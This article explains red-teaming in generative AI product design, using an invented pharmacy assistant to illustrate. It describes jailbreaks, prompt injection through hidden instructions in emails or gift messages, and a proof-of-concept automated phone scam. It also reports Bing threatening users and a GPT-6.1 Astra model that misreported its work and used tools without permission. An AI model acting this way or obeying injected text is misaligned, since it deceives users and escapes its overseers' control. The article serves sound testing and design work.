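# Red-teaming in the design of generative AI products, and how it differs from security red-teaming

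## What a red team is, and how the term reached generative AI

A red team is a group whose job is to make its own side's plan, system or product fail, so that the people responsible learn how it fails. Armies were the first to use such groups, which played the enemy in war games. Computer security specialists adopted the practice, and their red teams break into an organisation's systems with its permission. Since about 2022, companies that build generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) have used the term more loosely, for attempts to make a product produce harmful, false or forbidden material, preferably while they can still change it.

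Security red-teaming means simulating a realistic attack on an organisation's systems to test whether an attacker could get in and whether the defenders would notice. Product red-teaming means probing a generative AI product for misuse, harm and misleading behaviour, and using the findings to change the product. People commonly use "AI red-teaming" for both product red-teaming and security tests of AI systems, which causes a good deal of confusion.

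### From war games to break-ins

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel ("war game"), a tabletop game that Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son developed in Prussia in the early nineteenth century. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran military simulations for the US government, used the same colours, with red for the Soviet Union.

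Red teams did more than play the enemy. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a study by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, sorted them into surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates who attack a plan's assumptions, and outsiders who offer independent judgement. All three are groups that an organisation sets up to challenge itself. The study mentions attacks on computer systems in only one sentence, as an example of what a surrogate adversary might do. A former member of US Central Command's red team, writing in War on the Rocks, likewise described the work as an audit of the planners' assumptions. Product makers could also find a precedent in British military usage. wired-gov's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026), a notice about a Ministry of Defence manual, includes helping people to "produce a more robust product" among the purposes of red-teaming.

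The Defense Science Board also could not tell whether one red team had much effect on the missile-defence programme, a problem familiar to product teams. The red team consisted of about half a dozen young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees. They received no classified information about the American system and designed countermeasures to it, often building them from commercial electronics. Some of these devices worked in flight tests. The Air Force's red team used a more direct measure and counted itself successful when its data altered a development plan or a purchase, some twenty years before anyone judged chatbot red teams by what they changed.

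Howard (2021), in *red teaming (noun)*, traces the practice in computing to 1971, when the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run what were then called "tiger teams" against Multics, an early operating system. Majumdar and colleagues credit the National Security Agency with the first true security red teams, which assessed classified systems in the 1980s.

A security red team today has a fairly settled job. NIST, the US standards agency, reproduces the government's definition in its glossary entry *red team*: a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation, to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders, the "blue team". In practice, people with hacking skills choose a target, such as a customer database, and try to reach it. They may exploit a software flaw, trick an employee into giving up a password, or walk into the building.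 *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that they accept limits that prevent lasting damage. A blue team may or may not take part. Afterwards, it is usually clear whether the red team reached the database and whether any defenders on duty noticed.

### How the term widened, 2018 to 2023

Red teams first treated AI as another kind of system to attack. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* proposed red-team exercises for AI and cybersecurity in February 2018, and Microsoft set up its AI Red Team the same year. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the Microsoft team at first looked mainly for traditional security flaws and for ways to fool classical machine-learning models, which sort inputs into categories. An attacker fools such a model by altering an input until the model misclassifies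 it. For instance, people who run fraudulent banking pages crop or stretch the bank's logo so that an automatic detector lets the page through.

The security meaning still dominated in 2021. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, described AI red teams as professionals who take an adversary's perspective to find exploitable vulnerabilities, and thought such teams could form a "natural extension" of the security community. Microsoft's red team worked mostly on application security that year.

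Two papers in 2022 turned the word towards the text that a chatbot writes. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had in mind Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after users goaded it into posting racist messages. The researchers, at DeepMind and New York University, wanted to find such failures before release and without writing every test by hand. Their method had three steps:

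1. One language model (a program that generates text by predicting what comes next) wrote questions.
2. The chatbot under test answered them.
3. A classifier, here a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text, marked the answers.

The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the half a million questions, a rate of 3.7%. The researchers then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the chatbot gave an offensive reply. In the most aggressive setting the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the training had converged on one weakness in the chatbot.

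Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The workers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", producing 38,961 attacks. At each turn, a worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used choices of this kind to train a second model that scored replies for harmlessness, then used the scores to build safer versions of the assistant. They did not define "harmful" and relied on the workers' own judgement.

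The attackers were a language model in one experiment and crowdworkers of unknown expertise in the other, and an attack succeeded when a person or a classifier judged a piece of text to be bad. Neither experiment involved a break-in or a team of defenders. Ganguli and colleagues also included repair in their definition of red-teaming, which meant probing a model for harmful outputs "and then updating the model to avoid such outputs". A security red team, by contrast, can finish its work by demonstrating the attack and reporting it.

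OpenAI began bringing in outside red-teamers with the launch of its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT came out that November, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. Before releasing its Bing chatbot in February 2023, Microsoft had dozens of security and "responsible AI" experts probe it for hundreds of hours. In a blog post that August, Microsoft called AI red-teaming an "umbrella term" for probing both security and responsible AI, and gave examples that included model theft, stereotyping and the glorification of violence. It said its testers played regular users as well as malicious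 ones.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defined a red-team exercise as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, organisation or technical system. The 2023 US executive order on AI later used almost the same phrase for AI systems and gave examples of flaws, such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, and risks from misuse. That list is so broad that almost any deliberate probing of a model could count as red-teaming.

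What counts as AI red-teaming is still unsettled. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the AI definition "fuzzier" than the security one and reports that people often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with testing a model's capabilities. Participants in a CSET workshop generally agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods, though some practitioners think it need not involve playing an adversary. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, define it more strictly and treat the emulation of adversaries as its defining feature. Taken literally, their definition would exclude a tester who asks an innocent question and gets a dangerous answer, even though that may be the finding that matters most to a product designer.

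### A pharmacy assistant and its parts

To illustrate the terms, suppose a pharmacy chain adds an assistant to its app to answer customers' typed questions about medicines. The assistant can read a customer's order history and use it in its answers, but it cannot place or change orders. This example is invented and is not based on any real company's product or test results.

The assistant runs on a base model, a trained model that may serve many products. The pharmacy chain rents its base model from an AI developer, and a language tutor or a travel agency might rent the same one. The application is the whole product that people use, which here means the base model together with its instructions, filters, order records and chat window. Microsoft's Security Copilot, for instance, is an application that uses GPT-4 as its base model. Microsoft tests both base models and applications, because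 an application can be faulty even when its base model is sound. The pharmacy's model might explain ibuprofen correctly while the application gives it another customer's orders.

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, which users normally do not see. The pharmacy's system prompt might include "Refer anyone who asks about changing a dose to a pharmacist." A mitigation is any change meant to prevent a harm or make it rarer, such as retraining the model, redesigning the screen, or adding a filter that holds back replies stating a dose for a child. Microsoft recommends using several mitigations at once, on the security principle that one layer may catch what another misses.

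In a jailbreak, a user's input gets a model to produce something its training or instructions tell it to refuse. A customer might wrap a forbidden question about sedatives in a made-up story and get an answer. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user, and the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against the user's interest. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message with a hidden instruction, and the assistant's summary then presents the user with a malicious link. In the pharmacy app, the instruction might be in a gift message attached to an order. The attack works because language models often fail to distinguish the developer's instructions from the data they are processing.

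Testing is also difficult because a model can give different answers to the same question. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers often exclude the unlikely tokens first. In the chatbot that Perez and colleagues tested, the software drew only from the most probable tokens that together made up 80% of the total probability.

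Suppose a customer asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with the blood-pressure tablets they ordered last month, and the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "Check" as the first word and 0.3 to "Yes". About three in ten replies will then begin with "Yes". Each later word depends on the words before it, so two customers with the same question and order can get opposite advice.

This variation is deliberate because it gives the model a wider range of creative output, but it also means that a tester learns little from one safe reply. Microsoft warns that a prompt may fail to cause harm on the first attempt and succeed on a later one, whereas a traditional security tool generally gives the same result on the same input. Ganguli and colleagues used this variation by showing each worker two replies at every turn, which gave the worker twice as many chances to catch a harmful one. The product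 also changes between tests. Developers revise the system prompt in response to feedback, so testers may need to repeat a question that was harmless earlier.

If the pharmacy chain hires a red team, it could therefore get either hackers who try to break into the order records or a group that spends two weeks asking the AI product about ibuprofen, sedatives and children's doses, then meets with the designers. How does red-teaming change when it serves design, and how different does that make it from security work?

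## What makes red-teaming part of design

Red-teaming becomes part of design when its findings can alter the product that people end up using. A working definition has four conditions:

1. The product can still change.
2. The team may question the product's purpose and form as well as its outputs.
3. The findings reach someone with the power to act on them.
4. Someone probes the changed product again.

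Suppose testers notice that the pharmacy assistant sometimes tells customers to stop taking their blood-pressure tablets. A team allowed to judge only outputs will report some bad replies. A team allowed to question the design could also ask why the assistant discusses stopping prescribed medicines at all, or why its replies look as if a pharmacist wrote them. Testing again after a fix matters because fixes can cause new problems. A filter that blocks every reply mentioning a child's dose might also block a warning that a child has taken too much.

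Majumdar and colleagues recommend a similar cycle, in which an organisation tracks the problems a red team finds, ranks them by risk, makes changes, and checks that the changes have not introduced new problems. Without that cycle, they write, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". They do not expect a company to fix everything, and the definition above does not require it. A manager who hears that the assistant can be brusque may reasonably leave it that way, provided the manager could have chosen to change it.

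Companies also run usability tests, in which researchers watch people attempt ordinary tasks and note where they get stuck. A customer who quickly finds an answer about ibuprofen and likes the app counts as a success, even if the answer is dangerous given the medication they take. A practitioner quoted in *Designerly Understanding* (Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues, 2023) said that designers typically ask "do users like it or not", and called looking at the potential risks "the other test".

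At a launch review, managers weigh the evidence, which may include red-team findings, and decide whether to release the product. They are not looking for new failures. In an outside audit, people independent of the company check a product against a standard, often for a regulator or a customer. Auditors usually stay out of design decisions to protect their independence, and they may not start until the product is on sale.

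Suppose the pharmacy chain brings in twenty skilled testers a week before launch, and they try thousands of questions in six languages and write an excellent report. The chain has already announced the date, and nobody may change or delay anything, so the testing is not part of this product's design, however good it is. The report could still help support staff prepare for complaints, and if a manager uses it to plan the next version, it becomes part of that version's design.

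The lack of authority is a bigger problem than the week's notice. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, and if a director could postpone the launch, the same testers would help inform the largest remaining decision, which is whether to launch on schedule.

### What a finding can change

The table gives invented findings for the pharmacy assistant, each with one change it might lead to.

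| Part of the product | Finding | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The model confuses drug names in Polish | Rent a different model |
| Scope | No instruction makes advice on stopping prescribed medicines reliably safe | Cover only medicines sold without prescription |
| System prompt | The assistant guesses a child's weight | Tell the model to ask for it |
| Filters | Questions about sedatives get through inside made-up stories | Check the replies as well as the questions |
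| Interface wording | Customers think a pharmacist is typing | Rename the "Ask our pharmacy" button and label the replies |
| Access to data and tools | A gift message can steer the assistant's answer | Stop the model reading gift messages |
| Handover to a person | A customer who describes an overdose gets general advice | Show the emergency number and connect a pharmacist |
| Decision to ship | Dangerous answers persist after several repairs | Postpone or drop the assistant |

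Rewording a button takes almost no work, whereas replacing the base model means repeating most of the tests, because the new model will have its own weaknesses. A team that starts red-teaming late will therefore tend to recommend instructions and filters, even when the problem is the product's scope.

Companies sometimes reconsider the purpose of a feature. According to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, OpenAI indefinitely halted an "adult mode" because it wanted long-term research on how intimate chats with AI affect users and society. Newser does not attribute the decision to red-teaming, but a red team with a say in design could raise the same question.

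### Bing Chat, before and after launch

Microsoft's Bing chatbot of February 2023 is old now but unusually well documented. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of the preparations, begins in late summer 2022, when Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed the base model, GPT-4, without additional safeguards. The testers tried to produce harmful replies, find ways to misuse the model and learn what it could and could not do. Microsoft pointed out later in 2023 that testing the model first gives designers an early idea of which applications it suits.

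Dozens of experts then spent hundreds of hours probing the entire Bing Chat search product. Bing sent GPT-4 the user's question along with the recent conversation, the system prompt and the top search results, so testers of the bare model could not have seen how these worked together. Microsoft also used "non-adversarial stress-testers", who looked for shortcomings without acting as attackers.

Microsoft describes mitigations in many parts of Bing. Classifiers flagged harmful text in questions and replies, and Bing could then withhold a reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. Early evaluations suggested that Bing made unsupported statements more often about calculations, company finances, exact dates and prices. To discourage people from relying on such statements, Microsoft linked replies to their web sources and told users they were dealing with an AI. It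 also admitted people gradually from a waiting list, required them to sign in, and excluded child accounts. Microsoft credits red-teaming, stress-testing and measurement jointly for its mitigations, so readers cannot trace a particular change to a red-team finding.

Microsoft partly automated the testing of changed versions of Bing. Its experts wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, and a chatbot played the user in these conversations with Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the conversations, following guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with human ones. Microsoft updated this system whenever the product changed.

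All this comes close to the definition above, yet Bing still misbehaved in public within days. Prakash (2023) reported in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* that users found the chatbot moody. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Fiddles with Bing AI Chat Limits Again*, it berated customers and threatened some.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a 15 February blog post about the first week, said the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions. It gave two likely causes. A very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the user's tone, which could lead it into a style Microsoft had not intended.

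Two days later, Microsoft announced in its second *The new Bing & Edge* post that it was limiting conversations to five turns, each a question and a reply, and users to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the old conversation had to be cleared so that it wouldn't confuse the model. According to Microsoft's data, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns.

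The cap required no retraining. It changed the product so that people could no longer reach the conditions in which the model went wrong. It also cut short harmless conversations, and users complained. On 21 February, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* announced higher limits of six turns per conversation and 60 per day, along with plans to test a choice of tone, from "Precise" to "Creative". Microsoft later added a turn counter to the screen. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reported that by March the limits were ten turns per conversation and 120 per day.

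Hundreds of hours of testing did not prevent this, partly because they left time for few long conversations. Some early users chatted for two hours at a stretch, and 300 hours of testing, for example, would allow only 150 conversations of that length. Microsoft wrote on 21 February that long, intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing".

In its post of 15 February, Microsoft also said that people were using the chat for "social entertainment", which it had not fully envisioned. Testers who pictured a search tool would have had little reason to spend an evening talking to it. A team that had asked early on what else people might do with a search engine that could chat might have tested such long conversations, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

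Thurrott reports that Microsoft employees voiced concerns about the chatbot in November 2022. If those concerns included its behaviour in long conversations, Microsoft failed to act on a warning, and more hours of probing would not have solved that problem.

### What designers notice

User-experience (UX) designers routinely predict what people will do with a product, but they often join a project after someone else has chosen the AI model and decided what it is for. Liao and colleagues interviewed 23 practitioners, 17 of them designers and most from one large technology company. In the large companies, product managers usually defined the features. Many participants were unhappy about this, and one recalled mapping out an ideal customer journey, then learning that the technology could not support all of it.

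The researchers then gave each participant up to 25 minutes to solve a problem for an imaginary social network whose users were spreading misinformation by sharing articles they had not understood. The participants had to use an existing model that picks out an article's three most important sentences. They received its documentation and 20 articles with the model's output for each, and later a list of possible harms.

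Seventeen of the 23 proposed showing a summary beside each shared article. While working on such a feature, one experienced designer realised that it could make people read even less: "if I saw this I would definitely not click the article." This finding concerns the feature's purpose. Even accurate summaries could worsen the problem the feature was meant to solve, so a tester who only graded the summaries would miss this.

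Other participants restricted the model's use. Nine created what Liao and colleagues call "conditional designs", which treat different inputs or outputs differently. One applied the model only to longer articles, and another used it for factual reports but not opinion pieces. Ten tried to show users the model's limitations on the screen. After reading about the possible harms, participants often objected to using the model at all.

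Five of the six participants with little AI experience did not look through several examples of the model's output, compared with two of the other seventeen. Three of those six still felt they understood the model well, compared with two of the seventeen. The groups are very small, but the result suggests that inviting a designer to a meeting will achieve little unless the designer has also spent time with the model. Liao and colleagues therefore want designers to be able to test a model with their own examples. Because nobody built the features, the study cannot show whether the designers' caution would have prevented any harm.

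Some designers already probe models, though it often isn't formally part of their job. In *Designing Responsible AI*, Wang, Madaio and colleagues (2023) interviewed UX practitioners and specialists in responsible AI at a large technology company. They describe designers learning to look for possible harms and getting colleagues to do the same, prototyping with those harms in mind, and including them when they evaluate a product with users.

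Prototyping is the part of design closest to red-teaming. Designers traditionally try out an idea with paper sketches, or with a person secretly playing the part of the machine, but neither reproduces the variable answers of a real model. With "prompt programming", a designer writes instructions to an existing model in ordinary language and reads its output. No engineer has to build anything first, so the designer can discover a harmful tendency while the idea is still easy to abandon.

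Wang and colleagues describe much of this as hidden work. The specialists handled responsible AI as part of their formal jobs, whereas the designers did it informally. This makes the designers' work harder to rely on, because a designer who finds a problem may have no agreed way of reporting it to the person who can change the product.

In a scenario from Microsoft's *UX Matters*, clinicians are so impressed by a new AI system that they accept even its wrong recommendations. This affects women worst, since the system tends to underperform for them. If UX researchers had been involved, they could have identified the needs of clinicians and patients early enough to influence the choice of data and the evaluation criteria.

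### Red-teaming the whole project

Majumdar and colleagues would start red-teaming before there is a model to prototype with. In their view, red-teaming originated as critical thinking about a whole project, where a team challenged a plan's assumptions as part of deciding whether to approve it. They argue that AI companies have narrowed the practice to finding flaws in finished models, and so miss the chance to question the project in advance.

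The history only partly supports treating red-teaming as part of design, because the first red teams played an enemy in war games. But the practical argument doesn't depend on the history. Once a company has paid for a model and built an application around it, reconsidering whether it needed AI is expensive.

Majumdar and colleagues propose red-teaming at two levels. "Macro-level" red-teaming covers the whole system through seven stages of its life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. "Micro-level" red-teaming covers the model, and the team tries to find its limits and unexpected abilities before they cause trouble in use.

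At inception, the team might first ask whether a searchable table of drug interactions, checked by pharmacists, would serve the pharmacy chain's customers better than a chatbot. It would also get the chain to write down what the assistant must never do. During design, it would look at how customers might come to rely on the assistant too much and how the screen conveys uncertainty. Later it would examine which customers the data leave out, whether outside software introduces vulnerabilities, and whether the app can still partly work when an update fails. Once the assistant is running, the team would check whether anyone would notice its answers slowly getting worse. When the chain retires the assistant, it has to delete stored conversations and move customers to another service.

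The teams testing the model and the whole system should share their findings. If the system-level team learns that many customers write at night, when no pharmacist is on duty, the model testers should spend more time on emergencies. If the model testers find that it handles Polish poorly, the chain may need to reconsider where it launches.

Majumdar and colleagues have not tested this proposal in a company. They acknowledge that it would be hard to coordinate, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to systems whose behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. The proposal is also too broad. A red team that inspects backups and data deletion is doing work that a privacy officer or risk manager may already do, which makes "red-teaming" hard to distinguish from careful management. For a product team, the most useful part is probably the questioning at inception and design, when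 problems are easiest to fix.

### When testing comes last

In practice, red-teamers may get little chance to ask such questions. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China involved in red-teaming generative AI, including company testers, contractors, engineers and five university researchers. Eleven described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. Ren and colleagues say this treats red-teaming as "the last pass".

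A serious finding at that stage means expensive rework and perhaps a missed launch, so managers have a reason not to want one. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another contractor's team used weather-prediction software to generate false disaster reports, which the managers at first thought might make good publicity on social media. But the testers had also found a way to pause the sensors that fed the system, and the defenders could not repair the underlying flaw. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop.

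Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. They use "mediocracy" for companies that fix only enough to keep regulators away. An engineer at an e-commerce firm said the company would avoid being the least compliant in AI safety but "aim to be the second least".

Few of the red-teamers drew on research with users. When interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect, the red-teamers gave vague answers, such as "only consumers" of the company's platform. The account of a therapy chatbot shows what such research can add. Psychologists had advised the developers, and the chatbot's clinical questionnaires were sound in themselves, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them the questionnaires. The team shortened the questionnaires, a change that a search for forbidden words in the chatbot's replies would not have led to.

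Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, before companies have spent too much money on a design to reconsider it. But their interviews suggest that testers who work closely with developers can lose their independence of mind, a problem the paper calls "inertia". One interviewee said that red-teamers who know how colleagues trained a model look for bugs along the same lines and become less creative. Joining a project early gives a team more influence but also more time to absorb the project's assumptions. Bringing in people from outside the organisation, as Ren and colleagues suggest, would help, though outsiders may find it harder to get a design changed.

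The study cannot show how common these problems are, because the sample is small, the researchers recruited some participants through other participants, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. But it does explain how capable testers can do their work and still change very little.

Late tests can have large effects when managers are prepared to act on them. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra after internal evaluations. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It released the model on 3 September and said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions.

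OpenAI had planned to put its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. On 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had cancelled the release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

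Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. But it wrote better and could finish more difficult tasks without help.

The reports describe internal tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it, and do not call them red-teaming. They are still relevant to the pharmacy chain's last-minute sweep because OpenAI's researchers found the faults days or weeks before the planned release, and the company cancelled it. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI withdrew an over-flattering update to GPT-4o only after users had received it. OpenAI did not announce a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra to test again.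 It said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable.

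## Misuse, failures in ordinary use, and misleading behaviour

The faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra could appear without anyone attacking the model, and would have affected people using it for ordinary work. Product red-teamers look for such failures as well as for abuse, so they have to consider who is using the product, what that person wants, and who could be harmed.

Misuse means deliberately using a product to cause harm or to get something its makers forbid. A man might ask the pharmacy assistant which tablets would make his partner drowsy without her noticing. An ordinary-use failure is harm that results from using the product in good faith. A mother might ask how much paracetamol to give her toddler and get the dose for a ten-year-old. In both examples, the person at risk is someone other than the user.

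Intentions can also be mixed. Suppose a customer falsely claims to have a prescription to find out how much of a strong painkiller he can take. He wants advice that the pharmacy forbids, so this is misuse. But he is also the person most likely to come to harm, and offering to let him speak to a pharmacist might help him more than refusing would. Microsoft has its red team play a range of characters, including teenage pranksters and data thieves.

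Misleading behaviour is output that leads a person to a false belief or misplaced trust, whether or not anyone intended it. It can be part of misuse, as when a scammer gets a chatbot to deceive someone, or it can happen in ordinary use, as with the toddler's dose. The definition does not depend on whether a language model can intend to deceive, which a tester cannot observe directly. The tester can compare the output with the facts and judge what a customer would probably believe after reading it.

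### Microsoft's scheme, with three cases

Bullwinkel and colleagues use five headings to describe what Microsoft's red team finds. The system is the model or application under test, and the actor is the person the testers play. Under techniques, the testers record how they produced the failure, using three terms from security. A tactic is a stage of an attack, such as gaining access to the model; a technique is a method, such as a jailbreak; and a procedure is the list of steps someone else would need to reproduce the result. The weakness is the flaw that made the failure possible. The impact is what follows from it, such as an intruder gaining extra privileges on a computer system or a chatbot writing something harmful.

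Most of this scheme would be familiar to a security analyst, except that the actor may be a typical user who runs into a failure by accident. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* contrasts this with traditional security red-teaming, which mostly considers malicious adversaries. Including ordinary users lets testers record failures such as a chatbot giving a bereaved person bad advice, which would have no obvious place in a scheme that required an attacker. The wording still reflects the scheme's origins in security, since it defines a weakness as whatever makes "the attack" possible, even when there is no attack.

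The table shows three of Microsoft's cases. The last row is an addition to the scheme, which has no separate heading for the people harmed.

| | Automated scam | User in distress | Secretary and boss |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Language model | Chatbot | Image generator |
| Actor | Scammer | Distressed user | Ordinary user |
| Techniques | Jailbreak, then connection to speech tools | Conversations about painful subjects | Prompts that leave gender open, each run 50 times |
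| Weakness | Too little safety training | Unsuitable safety training | Bias in the model |
| Impact | Someone falls for a scam | The user's mental health may suffer | The pictures reinforce stereotypes |
| Who comes to harm | The person on the other end of the call | The user | Mostly people who never used the product |

In the scam case, the testers wanted to know whether a criminal could automate a fraud from start to finish. They got the model to accept the task and gave it information about methods of persuasion. They then connected it to text-to-speech and speech-to-text software, so that the target could talk to it as if to a person and hear natural-sounding replies. The speech tools were widely available and worked as their makers intended. The danger came from combining them with the model, so a tester who only read the model's text would probably have underestimated it. This was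 a proof of concept, so it doesn't show how many people would fall for such a call.

The second case, a distressed user, needs a different measure of success. A tester who plays a scammer succeeds when the model stops refusing, but a distressed user isn't trying to get past a refusal, and a curt refusal might be the worst reply. The testers play, for instance, someone who has lost a loved one or is thinking about self-harm, and read the replies as that person might. A cheerful list of tips could suit someone who has had a bad week but hurt someone in a crisis. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore think judging such replies takes human emotional intelligence and automated tools cannot do it alone.

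For the image generator, the testers wrote prompts about people in common situations, such as a secretary and a boss, without giving their gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Microsoft summarises the problem as a model "depicting only women as secretaries and men as bosses".

The testers had to repeat the prompt and count the results to find this, because the failure is in the pattern. A user who asked for one picture and got a male boss with a female secretary would have no reason to complain. Counting doesn't determine what the right pattern would be, though, and someone has to decide that before anyone can say whether a repaired generator has passed. The designers could aim for equal numbers of men and women, try to match the actual workforce, or ask the user to specify.

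### When an innocent user triggers the harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the same harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker does. They add that most safety research assumes an attacker and so overlooks how systems fail by accident.

They make the point only briefly, but it is plausible. A prankster who spends an hour coaxing the pharmacy assistant into recommending a ridiculous dose knows how he got the answer and is unlikely to follow it, while the mother who asked a simple question has no warning that the answer is wrong. A jailbreak also takes effort and some skill, whereas anyone can accidentally trigger a failure that requires only a simple question. The company can ban the prankster, but that would not protect the mother.

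Figures from Anthropic suggest that innocent questions about elections can be much more common than forbidden requests. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations in the company's consumer app were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.002% involved requests that broke its election rules, a ratio of roughly 250 to one. The second percentage is uncertain, because 0.002% of 250,000 is only five conversations. Frequency is also a poor guide to damage. A propagandist who gets a chatbot to write a false story can send it to thousands of people, whereas a wrong answer about a polling place may affect a single voter.

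The comparison also depends on the content being harmful to the person who reads it, as a wrong dose for a toddler is. A persuasive script for a telephone scam does no damage when someone asks for it by mistake, but a criminal can do a great deal of damage with it. So the pharmacy chain shouldn't adopt a general rule that accidents matter more. It should worry most about innocent customers when it tests advice on children's doses, and about malicious ones when it tests questions about sedating other people.

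### How a product can mislead

Misleading replies are often harder to spot than offensive ones because they can be polite and well written. The classifier that Perez and colleagues trained to recognise offensive text would probably not have flagged a courteous answer that gave the wrong dose. Testers need correct answers for comparison, so the pharmacy chain would need a pharmacist to write or check them.

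The simplest form of misleading behaviour is an invented fact. In 2024, experts rating chatbots for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* saw Meta's Llama 2 state that Californians could vote by text message, which nobody can do anywhere in the United States. A tester could ask the pharmacy assistant about the side effects of a plausibly named medicine that doesn't exist, or about an order that the customer never placed. The assistant should reply that it can't find the medicine or the order. The tester can also ask where an answer came from, because a model may give correct advice but cite a made-up leaflet to support it.

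Unwarranted confidence is harder to catch because the answer may be true. The customer who asks about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets may buy other medicines elsewhere, and the assistant has access only to orders placed with this chain. If it replies "Yes, that's safe", it may be right by luck. To test for this, the tester leaves out a fact that a pharmacist would need and checks whether the assistant asks for it or at least mentions the gap.

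The test should include some settled questions, since a product can also mislead people by expressing too much doubt. Anthropic's Claude called allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020 "a complex political issue", although several official reviews had upheld the result, and Proof News counted the answer as misleading. If the pharmacy assistant adds the same warning to every reply, customers will soon stop reading it, even when it matters.

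Flattery misleads when the model confirms a user's mistake because the user seems to want it confirmed. Testers can check for this with a pair of prompts. One tester asks neutrally whether it is all right to stop a course of antibiotics once you feel better. Another says that she has already stopped and is proud of listening to her body, and asks whether that was sensible. If the first gets a clear recommendation to consult the prescriber and the second gets congratulations, the assistant has put the user's feelings ahead of the medical advice. Testers need to repeat both versions, because replies vary even when the prompt is the same. They should also disagree with a correct answer a few times in a row, to see whether the assistant gives way without being given any new information.

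A chatbot may give the impression that it is a person or an expert without ever claiming to be one. A phrase such as "in my years behind the counter" would give that impression, and so would the button marked "Ask our pharmacy". A tester can ask, "Are you a pharmacist?", but should also thank the assistant for its years of training and see whether it accepts the compliment. Because customers can be misled by more than the wording of the replies, someone should also watch a few of them use the app and ask them afterwards who they think answered.

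The last form is persuasion that the user doesn't notice. For example, the chain's marketing department might add a line to the system prompt that encourages the assistant to mention the chain's own products. A customer with a headache might then get a sensible answer that recommends the own-brand tablets and omits a cheaper packet with the same ingredient. Every sentence may be true, but the customer can't see what the assistant would have recommended without the marketing line. A tester can find out by asking the same questions with and without the line and comparing the products the assistant names. The tester could also ask the assistant whether anything influenced its recommendation and check the answer against the system prompt.

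Whether that last example is a failure depends on what the chain considers fair. Human shop assistants also promote own-brand products, and customers mostly expect it, but they may not expect it from something that looks like medical advice. A red team can show managers how large the effect is and whether customers notice it, but the managers still have to decide how much promotion to allow.

### GPT-4o's flattering update

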